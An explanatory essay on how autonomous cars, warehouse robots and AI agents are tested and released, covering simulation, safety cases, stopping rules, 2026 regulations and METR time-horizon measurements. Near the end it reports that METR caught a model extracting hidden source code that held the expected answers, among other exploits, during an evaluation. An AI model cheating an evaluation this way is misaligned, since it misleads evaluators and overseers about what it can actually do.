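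Its weakness, as with tests on recorded drives, is that the software's decisions don't affect what happens next. In a related method, Waymo replays old drives through new software in a simulator, where the simulated car can leave the recorded path. Kusano and colleagues report that this uncovers previously unknown failures and mistakes that an earlier version did not make, but they don't say how many.

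A closed track adds real brakes, tyres and sensors. Waymo's crews rehearse each scenario with only one vehicle or person moving at a time, and mark lines that the others must not cross. The 70 scenarios with dummies are an example of what a track can confirm. But a track can't reproduce every kind of road or vehicle, so Waymo had to test conflicts with light-rail trains and some high-speed conflicts entirely in simulation.

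Supervised driving on public roads exposes the system to the real mix of situations, with a trained person ready to take over. It uncovered the 106 events missing from Waymo's scenarios. It also puts the public at risk if the supervisor stops paying attention, as happened in Tempe.

Companies and journalists have often judged supervised driving by counting disengagements, when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Feng and colleagues compare a disengagement rate of about one per 50,000 miles, from California's 2021 reports, with a human crash rate of about one per 530,000 miles. They acknowledge that critics consider disengagement rates biased, but still use the comparison to argue that driverless cars were much less safe than people. It can't support that conclusion, because most takeovers might have ended harmlessly without a person stepping in. If fewer than about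 one in ten would have led to a crash, the cars would have crashed less often than human drivers.

A company can also lower the count without making its system safer, by testing on easy roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. A cautious company that tests in a crowded city centre can therefore look worse than a careless one that tests on empty suburban streets.

A better measure is what would have happened if the human driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact predicted in simulation alongside those that occurred. The predictions depend on assumptions about how the other driver would have reacted, but they distinguish near misses from precautionary takeovers.

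### Trials for robots

A robot that drops a cup does little harm, so its maker can run many trials, but making them fair is difficult. A researcher who knows which program is running may place the cup a little more conveniently to help the one they prefer, and a gripper that wears out during the day will worsen the results of whichever program runs last. The Toyota Research Institute guarded against both problems by running blind trials in random order.

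A fair trial can still be too small to show a difference. Suppose one program succeeds in 25 of 50 trials and another in 32 of 50. The second leads by 14 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 points behind to 33 ahead. A tester needs roughly 280 trials of each robot to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 99% of the time. Many demonstrations of new robots include far fewer trials.

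Even a well-run trial covers only the tasks, objects and sites that the tester chose. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando proposes that every robotics paper include a short card listing the number of trials, the human interventions, the time spent on setup and calibration, what the robot does when it fails, and any excluded conditions. Authors would write "not measured" for anything they had not measured. He also wants separate tests after a move to a new site, after a software update, and during faults such as a lost network connection.

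Ando, who works at Panasonic, argues against averaging these results into one score, because a robot with excellent task performance but no safe way to stop should fail, however good its average. His scheme is a proposal, and he suggests checking it by seeing whether robots with better cards need fewer interventions later. Until someone does that, the card is useful because it makes omissions visible.

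### Recognising an unfamiliar input

A system may not need to handle every situation if it can detect the ones it can't handle. Some detectors flag an input when the model's confidence is low. Others measure how far the input lies from the training data, or run several models and check whether their outputs disagree. The system then slows down, stops or requests help. Amazon's advance check on Vulcan Pick's requests applies the same principle by sending unsuitable requests to people.

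When unfamiliar inputs are rare, even a detector with high accuracy can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the familiar ones. In 100,000 scenes, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 4,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 54 is real. A car that stopped for every alarm would be useless. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more unfamiliar scenes.

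An unfamiliar input can also be safe. A van in a new colour may be far from the training data but safe to follow. When a model relies on a shortcut, a familiar-looking input can be a problem because the model is confident for the wrong reason. For example, two hospitals may use the same side markers on their X-rays for different groups of patients, and no single image would look odd.

A warning is useful only if the system responds to it properly. Uber's software labelled the woman in Tempe an unknown object several times without braking, and Waymo's car in San Antonio drove into water it had detected. Detection must also be fast, because a car at 45 mph travels 33 feet in the half-second a detector might need. Ando therefore recommends measuring how quickly a robot detects that it has left its intended conditions and how safely it then scales back its operation.

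### Known, unknown and the safety case

ISO 21448, the international standard mentioned earlier, gives developers a way to track what these tests have covered. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and sorts situations into four areas. The examples come from the cases above.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A single dark traffic signal that the car treats as a four-way stop | A pedestrian stepping out from behind a double-parked truck |
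| **Unknown** | A van in a colour the software has never met | A pickup towed backwards at an angle, before December 2023 |

Scenario tests reduce the risk from known hazards. Searches and road testing look for unknown hazards, which engineers can work on once they are found. Dividing hazards into known and unknown is a good guide to planning, but nobody can count the hazards that are still unknown. The Good-Turing estimate gives the likely share of unseen situations, but not how many of them are dangerous.

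The developer then has to explain why the results show that the system is acceptably safe. A safety case does this with a main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each. For a driverless service, one smaller claim might be that the cars cope when traffic signals fail. To do so, they must recognise a dark signal, take turns crossing, and get help quickly when they ask for it. Track tests could provide evidence that the cars recognise dark signals and take turns, but showing that they get help quickly would need a simulation of the whole fleet. Writing the argument out makes it easier for a reviewer to notice if that simulation is missing.

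UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover. It lists hazards and weaknesses that a developer must address or justify leaving out, but it has no fixed pass mark and does not prescribe particular road tests. It also calls for independent assessment. This matters because the company seeking approval writes the case, and a persuasive argument can still be wrong. An update to the product can also undermine a case that was sound when it was written.

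### Releasing in stages

Limiting a system's operating conditions makes the case for releasing it easier to support. Waymo's service in the Phoenix suburbs covered roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, but in San Francisco and central Phoenix it began on streets with limits of 30 mph or less and excluded tunnels and roundabouts. Before allowing driving in light fog, Waymo reran its entire set of scenarios with simulated fog. Kusano and colleagues describe how the company starts in a small area and expands, sometimes within months, as evidence accumulates.

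The early stages provide limited evidence. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* reports no injuries over that distance, which the company completed in January 2023. It lists two crashes serious enough for a federal database and 18 minor contacts. By the rule of three, a million miles without an injury crash is compatible with a rate of up to three per million miles. Waymo's current estimate for human drivers in its five areas is about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. The first million miles could therefore rule out a very dangerous car, but not show much more.

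A stopping rule specifies in advance which events will halt or reverse an expansion. Suppose human drivers in an area have four injury crashes per million miles, and the rule stops the service if its cars have two or more in the first 500,000 miles. Cars with three times the human crash rate would trigger the rule about 98% of the time. Cars with one-fifth the human rate would trigger it about 6% of the time, which is a tolerable risk of a false alarm. Cars that match the human rate would trigger it about 59% of the time, so the rule can't reliably distinguish cars that are slightly safer than human drivers from cars that are slightly more dangerous.

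A company should write the rule down beforehand because, under pressure to grow, it can excuse almost any single crash. The rule should also cover dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. A rule based on injuries alone would not have stopped Waymo's cars after they passed school buses or entered closed freeway lanes.

### What regulators now require

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and the manufacturer must prepare a safety case covering hardware, software and operations. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door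 to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

The mileage requirement is very low. Fifty thousand miles without a crash is compatible with a rate of up to 60 crashes per million miles, about 30 times the reported human rate that RAND used. RAND's imagined fleet of 100 cars would cover the distance in less than a day. Nearly all the evidence of safety therefore has to come from the safety case, so the quality of the state's review matters much more than the mileage.

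The rules also strengthen supervision after release. Companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, which depend less on a test driver's caution than disengagements do. The department can limit a fleet's size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather it drives, as it did in November when it barred Waymo from freeways. Local emergency officials can declare an area closed, and companies must then direct their cars to leave within two minutes. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* reports that the emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. Other provisions take effect later.

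The United Nations' vehicle-standards forum approved its own rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Makers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulations are credible, record safety data and keep monitoring the cars after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, adds that makers must combine virtual, track and road tests and document a safety case.

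The rules contain few fixed tests. In a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's account, also notes that there is no single performance threshold. This has an advantage, because a maker could tune its software to a fixed test, but it also means that approval will depend on how much expertise each national authority has.

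The rules exist in two versions with different legal effects. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the version under a 1958 agreement lets manufacturers sell a vehicle made in one member country in the others without further checks. The version under a 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China supported, does not provide this mutual recognition. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says that countries may write that version into their own law.

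The 1958 version, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The draft fails if more than a fifth of the 62 countries object, which means at least 13. Otherwise it takes effect around 30 January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the June vote, but that was too early for this version. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, says the rules are the start of a changing framework and do not prove that the technology is safe.

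### Testing what nobody thought of

The main objection to all these methods is that testers can vary only what they think of. Searches and learned simulators reduce the problem because they can combine events in ways no engineer would have written down, but they are still limited to the kinds of events someone chose to include. Feng and colleagues' network, for example, could generate a three-car trap but not a power cut. After more than ten years of road testing at Waymo, a quarter of the reviewed events were still missing from its engineers' scenarios.

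Defenders of staged release reply that it is itself a test, and the only one with the real mix of situations. They are right about that, and a good stopping rule limits the harm the test does. In the example above, a car three times as dangerous as human drivers would have its second injury crash after about 170,000 miles on average. Human drivers would average 0.7 injury crashes over that distance, so stopping there limits the expected number of extra crashes to between one and two. Without the rule, the expected number over the full 500,000 miles would be four.

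Pedestrians, including children getting off school buses, have not agreed to take part in tests of self-driving cars on public roads. Passengers choose to ride, and the company earns the revenue. Cities that get the service later benefit because faults were found in the first cities. If the cars prove safer than human drivers, people in the first cities benefit too, but they bear the risk before anyone knows whether the cars are safer.

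This is a good reason to give the people exposed to a test some control over its conditions, as well as a published stopping rule and prompt reports of failures. California's emergency officials now have such control during an incident. In Texas, the Austin school district could only ask Waymo to stay off the roads while children were boarding their buses, and Waymo refused.

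## How long does it take to get from a demonstration to a dependable service?

The time it takes depends on which events are chosen as the start and end. Google took 11 years to get from the start of its self-driving project to driverless rides for the public. Those rides came 25 years after the first famous self-driving demonstration, and no driverless service dependably includes freeways yet. The time for warehouse picking also varies with the events chosen.

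### Driving since 1995

In July 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of about 2,800 miles. The researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. Ten years later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a race held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. No entrant had got further than eight miles the year before. The five vehicles drove with no human help, but they met no pedestrians or ordinary traffic.

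Google began its self-driving car project, now Waymo, in 2009. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, quoted in Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, says freeways were a target from the start. Around 2014 Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work, took a demonstration ride around Palo Alto that he remembers as perfect. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had thought the technology was very close. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, and by 2026 it was providing more than half a million trips a week.

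Waymo began offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area on 12 November 2025. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways* reports that only some riders could take them at first. Waymo suspended the rides on 11 November 2026, after its cars had repeatedly entered closed lanes. Kelety's (2026) *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* reports that the service had reached five markets by then, and that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. On freeways, the company has therefore returned to a stage of testing that it had passed on Phoenix's ordinary streets by 2020.

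Without freeways, Waymo's service is incomplete for some customers. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman says airport trips are a huge part of the value Waymo could gain, but are a real problem without highways.

### Picking since 2015

Amazon held its first robot picking contest in 2015. By 2023 its Robin arms were sorting up to five million packages a day, an easier task than picking. Its Vulcan Pick system began handling customers' orders in October 2024, but people still finished more than a quarter of the requests sent to it in early 2025.

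Rivière and Denain classed picking varied goods as a production deployment in February 2026, while noting that Amazon's Vulcan robot had officially been in beta a year earlier. They also report that Amazon has more than a million robotic units, most with limited autonomy. The number of robots is therefore a poor measure of progress in picking.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Interval | What it measures |
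|---|---|---|---|
| Drive across the US, 1995 | Public driverless rides, 2020 | 25 years | Progress of the whole field |
| DARPA race, 2005 | Public driverless rides, 2020 | 15 years | From an empty course to limited city streets |
| Google's project, 2009 | Public driverless rides, 2020 | 11 years | One organisation's development time |
| Karpathy's ride, about 2014 | Public driverless rides, 2020 | About 6 years | From a faultless demonstration to a limited service |
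| Google's project, 2009 | Public freeway rides, 2025 | 16 years | Time to reach an original target, since suspended |
| First picking contest, 2015 | Large-scale package sorting, by 2023 | At most 8 years | Success at an easier task |
| First picking contest, 2015 | Vulcan Pick's trial, 2024 | About 9 years | Start of a pilot with people as backup |
| First picking contest, 2015 | Varied picking with little human help | More than 11 years so far | Dependable work without a person finishing it |

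The fourth row is probably the most useful for someone who has just watched an impressive demonstration, but it is based on one person's memory of one ride. Google's project had not begun in 2005, which is a weakness of the second row, even though that row may look more objective.

Whether driverless taxis have arrived depends on what "driverless" means. Waymo removed the driver from the car in 2020, but Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, objects that its cars still need remote staff and people to clean them and plug them in. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. No company yet runs a taxi service without people on call. Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention will decide whether such services make a profit, but the companies don't publish it.

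### What people predicted

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. By 2017, Waymo was giving rides to selected members of the public around Phoenix, but with an employee at the wheel. Brin was right if those rides count, but driverless rides open to everyone came about three years later than he predicted.

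In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis in 2020. Neither happened. Brooks reports that in October 2025 Musk said Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin would grow to 500 vehicles by December, but by November the plan was to double the fleet, which Brooks puts at 30. Musk also wanted to expand the service to six other cities by the end of the year, but it reached none of them in time.

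Other companies made similar mistakes. Nissan said in 2013 that it would have self-driving cars ready for sale by 2020. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true. He uses a strict definition of self-driving, but most forecasts of this kind would be wrong even under a looser one.

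Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year, so they fail only if something happens early, whereas the executives' forecasts fail if it happens late. Because most things in this field take longer than expected, Brooks's form of prediction is much safer, and a very distant date would be safer still. His record is good evidence that the executives were too optimistic, but weaker evidence that he can predict when something will happen.

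Brooks was also too pessimistic about the most important case. He predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited part of one major US city, would come no earlier than 2032. He accepts that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but does not count his prediction as wrong because people help the cars remotely and the cars are less flexible about where they stop. A commenter in a forum thread by calvinfo, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, accuses him of bending the rules to protect his record. The criticism seems fair for this prediction. A passenger in 2018 would have recognised Waymo's service as the one Brooks described, although the remote staff he points to still matter for its cost.

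Other pessimists have also been wrong. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that it was hard to imagine finding the rules that would let a computer turn left across oncoming traffic. Google's self-driving cars were on public roads within about six years. Benjie Holson also underestimated robots, which passed his household tests within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. All three men underestimated what a machine could do at all, whereas Musk and the other executives mostly underestimated how long it would take to make one dependable.

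### Does each nine cost the same?

Karpathy explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99% of the time has two. He claims that each further nine takes the same amount of work. He estimates that his team at Tesla added two or three nines in about five years, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years.

The number of nines depends on the unit used to measure reliability. Patel estimates that human drivers make one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. That is about 5.6 nines per mile, 4.9 nines per five-mile trip and less than one nine per year. But when failures are rare, the difference in nines between two versions of a system hardly depends on the unit, because switching from miles to trips multiplies both failure rates by the same number. Karpathy's claim is about such differences, so it makes sense in any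 unit.

A hypothetical car that makes a mistake every ten miles is 4.6 nines short of Patel's human rate. At Karpathy's pace, closing that gap would take 8 to 11.5 years. Google's 11 years fall within that range, but this is weak support because the starting point is invented and Karpathy was unsure how many nines his team had achieved.

His claim is more optimistic than the calculation for household robots, in which each additional nine of reliability multiplies the data needed by at least 100. Under that calculation, a company could keep adding nines at a steady pace only if its data grew at least 100-fold each time, or if its engineers found fixes that needed no new data.

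A proper test would require failure rates for the same task under the same conditions, over at least three nines, and the money or working hours spent on each nine. No company appears to have published such a record, and the available substitutes are poor. The winner of the 2017 picking contest failed in 28% of its grasps, and Vulcan Pick failed in 9% of its attempted extractions in early 2025. That is an improvement of only half a nine in more than seven years, but it understates the progress because Vulcan worked with far more products on much harder shelves.

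California's disengagement reports are no better. The commenter who criticised Brooks cites about 10,000 miles per disengagement for Waymo in 2024 and 28,000 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. By that measure Zoox was nearly three times as reliable, yet Brooks puts it about two years behind Waymo. The difference in mileage more likely reflects where the companies tested and when their safety drivers chose to take over.

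### A measured case in software

METR has measured something similar for language-model agents, using a method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, has each agent try them, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. Task length means how long a person would take, not how long the agent works. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

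*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%. The previous best results were 1 hour 50 minutes and 20 minutes, so both horizons rose by about a quarter.

The curve also gives an estimate for higher reliability. In a simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons give b ≈ 0.81. The curve then predicts 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 29 seconds, and 90% success on tasks of about nine minutes. Going from 90% to 99% on tasks of the same length would therefore require a 19-fold increase in the 50% horizon, or a little over four doublings. The next nine would also take about four. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate and b stays the same, each nine takes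 about the same time, as Karpathy claims.

But b may not stay the same. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes. The first is about 14 times the second, compared with 5.5 times for GPT-5. Extending Opus 4.6's curve to 99% success gives a horizon of nine seconds, which would make it worse than GPT-5 at very short tasks. More likely, the curve is unreliable that far from the data. METR corrected an error in its calculations that March, and it had also moved to a larger set of tasks since testing GPT-5. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger set, most results stayed within their earlier ranges of uncertainty, so the change of tasks probably explains only part of the difference between the two models.

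METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It predicts that the trend at higher reliability will resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. An 80% success rate does not mean that an agent fails at random one time in five. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a user who reruns a failed task may get another failure.

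The newest results show faster growth but are harder to interpret. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. In a second-hand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, four doublings take a little over 14 months. If the working week means 40-hour tasks completed with a 50% success rate, the task length at an 80% success rate would be about seven hours using GPT-5's ratio between the two, but only about three using Opus 4.6's.

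Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, among other exploits. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. An employer would also have to decide whether work that passes its checks by cheating counts as a success.

### Are the intervals getting shorter?

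Waymo now opens in new cities much faster than before. By Brooks's count, it operated in three US cities at the start of 2025 and five at the end. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 at the beginning of September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). That is nine new cities in about eight months, compared with the five Waymo had promised for the whole year. The exact number depends on how one counts, as WFTV gives 13 operating areas in November.

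Brooks also predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In January 2026 he thought Waymo would have to increase its number of cities fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Starting from 14 cities, it would need about a 3.6-fold increase. If it repeated this year's growth, it would end 2027 with about 39 cities, so his prediction would still hold, but by a much smaller margin than he expected.

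Patel argues that other AI products should have a head start over driverless cars, because general models already provide the basic perception and common sense that took much of the work on those cars. Putting such a model into a new kind of work might then be like taking a driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. He adds that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agrees about the cost but questions how much general models already provide, because they still have many gaps.

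Early evidence from robotics gives Patel some support. Language models have rapidly become better at supervising a robot's control program. Anthropic found that earlier models made the program lose most of its performance, while the best current ones reduce it only slightly.

New conditions, however, have slowed Waymo. It needed five more years to go from the Phoenix suburbs to public freeway rides, and then had to suspend them. Flash floods interrupted its service in the southern cities it had recently entered. Denver will test it with regular heavy snow. In January 2026 Brooks noted that Waymo had made no promises about cities with significant snow. Its opening in Denver in September was therefore quick, but it came before winter.

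Familiar streets can still cause trouble. Brooks describes an empty Waymo car in San Francisco that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back, while he stood in the road to stop the car. He thinks a human driver would have turned around, and infers that a remote assistant eventually told the car to do so.

Companies that started later have not clearly been faster. Cruise, founded in 2013, opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in 2022, about nine years later. General Motors closed the business in December 2024. Zoox, founded in 2014, opened to the public in Las Vegas in 2025, after 11 years, which is as long as Google took. Both companies did most of their work before today's general models existed, so their timelines can't show how long a company starting now would need.

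Waymo is expanding faster, but mostly by repeating a service it already knows how to run. It can reuse much of its software and experience in a city with similar streets and weather. Freeways, floods and snow require new behaviour, and the record gives little sign that the time from demonstration to dependable service is shrinking for these conditions. Progress is clearly faster for software agents, but METR measures it on self-contained tasks with answers that a program can check. Faisal reports that no model met the standard on work that depends on judgement.

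### How much can two sectors prove?

Google took 11 years to reach public rides and Amazon took nine and a half to reach a picking pilot, but two cases are too few to establish a rule of about ten years. Even if they were random draws from a bell curve of such projects, the 95% range for the average would run from less than one year to almost 20. They also aren't random, because driverless cars and warehouse robots attract attention partly for how long they took, while a product that worked within a year seldom becomes an example of a deployment gap.

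The two sectors also depend heavily on one company each, Waymo and Amazon, and both could afford to wait. A poorer company might have given up after five years, and a project that ends without producing a service has no interval to include. Leaving out such failures makes success look quicker and more certain than it was for the people who started. Including unfinished projects would help, but their final durations are unknown. In home cooking, for example, robots can grill meat or make a sandwich, but Rivière and Denain found none that had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta.
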